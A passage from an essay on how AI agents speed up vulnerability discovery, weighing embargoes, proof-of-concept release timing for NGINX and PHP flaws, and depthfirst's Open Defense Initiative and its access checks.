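Defenders have some advantages. They can scan a program before they release it, and a company can read its own private code when outsiders can't. One fix to a shared program protects everyone who installs the fix. But attackers need only one flaw that works. They don't have to write patches or wait for embargoes to end, and they can compare a patched program with the old version to see what was wrong.

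Agents speed up that comparison. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes embargoes less useful. An open-source project often has to discuss and test a repair in public before releasing it. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster.

An attacker's chance of finding a flaw depends on how many the defenders repair. Suppose a program has ten flaws, defenders find eight, and an attacker's agent has a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains. If the defenders repair all eight, the attacker has a 75% chance of finding at least one of the other two. If they repair only four, six remain and the chance rises to 98%.

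This treats every remaining flaw as equally easy to find, which understates the risk to the defenders. A flaw that an agent has found but nobody has fixed, like the four in their queue, is more dangerous than one no agent has found, because an attacker with a similar agent will probably find it too. Calif and Wiz both found the PHP flaws, and agents from depthfirst and Ethiack found the same flaw in OpenClaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

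The long-term outlook is better. Anthropic expects models to eventually make software much safer by catching flaws before release, though it warns of new risks while flaws are found quickly and patched slowly. Stenberg points out that the flaws now being found already existed, so fixing them is an improvement. He expects the discoveries to slow down at some point and says new findings tend to be less serious. But programmers are also writing new code faster than before, and that code contains new flaws.

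Companies that own their code and update it quickly probably already benefit from flaws being found faster. People who run old versions of volunteer-maintained software may be worse off for some years, because attackers can search that software as cheaply as anyone else and fixes come late or never.

### When to publish a proof of concept

depthfirst took a risk by releasing its NGINX demonstration program on the day of the patch, but a public proof of concept does have legitimate uses. Administrators can test whether their own servers are vulnerable, security firms can check that their blocking rules work, and outsiders can see whether the finder has exaggerated. Its supporters add that a capable attacker will work out the flaw from the patch anyway.

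According to Sanabria, the finders of the PHP flaws, Calif and the security firm Trail of Bits, by contrast apparently had working attack programs but didn't release them, and the programs that other people published didn't work. This may have given administrators valuable time. The comparison with NGINX is imperfect because the PHP flaws are unusually hard to exploit. Sanabria also mentions research suggesting that public attack programs are a poor guide to whether criminals have their own, so withholding one can't guarantee safety.

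Still, delaying the program's release does defenders little harm in a case like NGINX, where administrators can check their version number and settings without attacking anything. Waiting the conventional 45 days would have given a company that installs updates once a month at least one chance to install the patch. depthfirst could have published the warning and the patch advice immediately and withheld the program until the 45 days had passed.

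After the PHP episode, OpenAI drew up a five-stage disclosure plan that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). This is sensible, since maintainers usually know which companies and suppliers have to prepare before the public announcement.

### The Open Defense Initiative

depthfirst launched its Open Defense Initiative on 12 May 2026. It offers up to $5 million in credits for using its platform to projects whose failure would affect many others, such as software built into critical infrastructure or widely sold products. The company accepts projects on a rolling basis, as capacity allows.

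The main danger is that an impostor could use the offer to find flaws in someone else's software, so depthfirst checks two things before granting access:

- **Identity.** Applicants have to apply from an address tied to the project, have an account that its records list as a maintainer's or that has a long history of accepted work, and post a short public confirmation.
- **Authority.** They need the right to approve changes to the code, or permission from someone who has it. depthfirst also asks a second maintainer to confirm the application.

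These are good safeguards, but asking for a second maintainer could be awkward for projects that have only one. Those are often the projects that most need help, and depthfirst doesn't explain how it handles these projects.

The only detailed results depthfirst published with the launch were the 12 flaws in FFmpeg. It does not appear to have said since then how many projects it has admitted, how much of the $5 million they have used, or how many flaws they have repaired as a result. The one maintainer quoted at the launch, Trustin Lee of the networking projects Netty and Armeria, welcomed the offer but reported no results.

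For Mythos, Anthropic instead selected organisations itself, and those it added in June had to meet its security requirements. Selection makes more sense for a model that can also build attacks, because one careless partner could expose it. But people at a laboratory may never have heard of a small project that thousands of products depend on. Open application lets that project put itself forward, although depthfirst still makes the final choice.

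Maintainers who apply to depthfirst can choose when to scan their code and can deal with the findings at a manageable pace. Anthropic searches more than 1,000 open-source projects on its own initiative, so many maintainers receive reports they never asked for, and Anthropic says some have asked it to slow down. But depthfirst also scans some projects without being asked, including Linux and curl, and their maintainers have no more control over the timing than those Anthropic contacts.

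Neither approach adds many people to review the reports. Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers working in their free time, and wants the corporations that use such software to contribute both money and staff. In cash, $5 million would pay 25 maintainers $200,000 each for a year, but projects can spend depthfirst's credits only on its product.
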